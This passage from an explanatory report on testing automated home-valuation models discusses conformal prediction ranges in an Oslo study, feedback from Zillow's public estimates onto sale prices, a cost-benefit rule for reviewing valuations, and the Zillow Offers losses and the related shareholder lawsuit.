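4. Every new estimate gets a range of 16% either way. For an estimate of 300,000, that is 252,000 to 348,000.

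The method assumes that the new homes resemble the 1,000 test sales so closely that nobody could tell from the data which group a home came from. If they do, at least 90% of the new sale prices should fall inside their ranges on average, even if the errors do not follow a bell curve.

Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, tried this on 26,362 sales of flats in Oslo. Their model was fairly accurate, with 71% of estimates within 10% of the sale price and 94% within 20%. Across the city as a whole, the ranges contained the sale price close to the intended 90% of the time. But even the method with the narrowest ranges typically gave a range about 32% of the sale price wide, roughly the width in the example above.

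*The Architecture of Trust* (2025) recommends conformal ranges for property valuation and gives the example "$480,000-$520,000 with 95% coverage". The width of that range is only 8% of the price, a quarter of the width in Oslo, even though the coverage target is stricter. A lender would probably get wider ranges in practice. The paper also makes a more practical suggestion, that the software should show what would narrow the range, such as including sales from the next neighbourhood.

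Coverage can also be good for a whole city but poor in parts of it. If 95% of prices fall inside the range in one half of the city and 85% in the other, the average is 90%. Hjort and colleagues found such uneven coverage when they gave every flat a range of the same width in kroner. Setting a separate width for each city district helped, as did giving nearby sales more weight. The best method overall predicted a low and a high price for each flat, much as in the Dakar study, then adjusted both using past errors.

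Hjort and colleagues cite a proof that a range can have guaranteed coverage for every possible kind of home only if it is infinitely wide. A tester therefore has to choose which groups of homes matter and check the coverage in each, which leaves a smaller sample for each check. If a lender tests a sound 90% range on 100 sales, the measured coverage could easily fall anywhere from 84% to 96% by chance.

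The first of the Oslo researchers works for the valuation company that supplied the data, though the team has published its code. The random split of the 2016 and 2017 sales is a more important limit, because the model and the ranges drew on sales from the same months as the test. The researchers say they did not study price changes over time thoroughly. Their results therefore can't show how reliable the ranges would be when prices change direction.

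A published estimate can also influence the sale price that testers later compare it with. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, estimated that a $10,000 increase in Zillow's public estimate, the Zestimate, raised the sale price by about $1,500. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and the estimate is $330,000, or 10% too high. At that rate, the estimate would raise the sale price to about $304,500, and testers would measure an error of only about 8.4%.

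If a model trains on prices that its own estimates have influenced, it will underestimate its error. Malik and Manzoor show mathematically that this could in theory continue until prices no longer reflect what buyers want at all. Their data support the assumptions behind that argument but don't show that this has happened. The problem mainly arises with estimates that buyers and sellers can see, so it should affect a lender's private model less.

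### When reviewing every figure is worth the cost

A firm can compare the cost of reviewing a figure with what the review is likely to save:

expected saving = chance that the figure is bad × share of bad figures the reviewer catches × loss avoided each time

Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of bad figures and each catch avoids a loss of 10,000. If 1% of figures are bad, a review saves 0.01 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 60 on average. If 0.3% are bad, it saves 18. If each review costs 40, the firm should review every figure in the first case and only a sample in the second.

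A full review of 20,000 figures a month costs 800,000. It saves 1.2 million at the higher error rate but only 360,000 at the lower one.

A clean sample of 100 can't show whether the firm's share of bad figures is above or below the break-even point of 0.67%. If the reviewer catches 60% of bad figures, such a sample rules out only shares above 4.9%. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.67%, the firm would need 748 clean draws. These would cost about 30,000, which is cheap compared with reviewing a whole month's figures unnecessarily.

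The rule works better when the firm applies it to each group separately. In the stratified example, a review saves an estimated average of 30 for an ordinary home, 600 for a new-build flat and 1,200 for a flat above a shop. The firm should review all 2,000 flats in the last two groups, at a cost of 80,000, and sample the rest. It could expect to catch 144 bad figures and avoid losses of 1.44 million.

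The size of the loan also affects the calculation. If a lender advances 100,000 on an estimate of 300,000, discovering that the estimate is 30% too high probably avoids no loss.

The formula leaves out some things that could change the answer:

- Reviewers also reject good figures. If they wrongly reject 2% of them and each rejection leads to a second valuation costing 500, that adds about 10 to the cost of every review.
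- A review avoids a loss only if it happens before anyone relies on the figure.
- One fault can affect thousands of homes at once. A firm that could survive 100 separate losses spread over ten years might not survive them all in the same month, so it may sensibly pay more for reviews than the average suggests.

The formula's result also depends on whose losses are counted. An American lender with an appraisal waiver is not responsible for the home's value, so its own loss from an inaccurate valuation may be close to zero, and under the formula it would never review. The result would be different if the formula included the losses of the company that buys the mortgage, or of a buyer who overpays because nobody told her the price was too high. A regulator that leaves the choice to the firm should expect it to count only its own losses.

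### Zillow Offers: what past accuracy could not show

Zillow also used its models to buy homes. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes directly from owners, repaired them and resold them. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

The Zestimate, the model behind the business, had a good record. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to the American securities regulator, gives a median error of 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes. The report also shows that Zillow sold 15,436 homes that year and wrote down the value of its unsold homes by $407.9 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax.

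The good record was a poor guide partly because the Zestimate estimates what a home is worth today, while Zillow needed to know what the home would sell for months later, after repairs. A company that pays exactly today's value, expecting a 4% rise to cover its costs, loses money if prices stay flat, even though the valuation was perfect. Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

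The market was cooling by then. Fortune (2021) cited Bank of America figures for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, apparently the range in which Zillow bought most. In May 2021, the number of sales was 48% higher than a year earlier, but by the time of the closure this growth had slowed to about 3%.

Zillow had a warning while its business was still doing well. It aimed to keep its result on each home within 2% of break-even, but in the second quarter of 2021 it made 5.76%, which meant that its forecasts were far outside their target range. An executive told investors that a good part of the profit came from rising prices. A tester should take an error of that size as seriously when it makes money as when it loses money.

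Checking purchases against later sales would have given the next warning too late. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so most of the homes it had just bought had no resale price yet. A company that buys faster will own more homes before the first resale prices come in.

Another difficulty is that owners choose whether to accept an offer. Suppose the offers are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and a forecast standard deviation of 10%. If owners know exactly what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that, the company buys half the homes and overpays by 8% on average, even though a test on all homes would find no bias.

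Real owners are less well informed, and some will take a low offer for a quick sale, so the effect on Zillow was probably smaller. It is also hard to separate from that of the cooling market. A company in this position should measure its errors on accepted offers alone, since those are the homes it buys.

### The prices Zillow actually offered

Shareholders who sued Zillow blamed its management as well as its forecasts. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), an order of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out their allegations, which the judge had to assume were true at that stage. Zillow denied fraud.

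Originally, according to the shareholders, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate before Zillow made its first offer. From February 2021, Zillow used the Zestimate itself as the first offer in some markets, with no expert involved. When Zillow then fell behind its buying targets, it allegedly added "overlays" that raised offers by an average of 4% to 8%, well above the prices its algorithm and analysts supported.

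The same court's 2024 order also includes the allegation that purchases more than doubled in one quarter after the overlays began. Zillow had credited the growth to better pricing models and strong demand. The allegation is plausible because more owners would accept higher offers, but the causes Zillow named could also have contributed.

In October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). It did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval. The case was about what Zillow had told its shareholders, so the settlement does not establish why the company overpaid.

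About $304 million of Zillow's write-downs that year came in the third quarter. Spread over the 9,680 homes it bought in that quarter, this is about $31,000 each, or 8% of its average sale price that year. If most of those purchases included an overlay of 4% to 8%, this rough calculation suggests that the overlays could account for half or more of that quarter's write-down.

If Zillow's staff raised offers after the model had produced its figure, the model was only part of the problem, and no test of the Zestimate could have found the rest. Zillow could have found it by comparing a random sample of its actual offers with independent appraisals.
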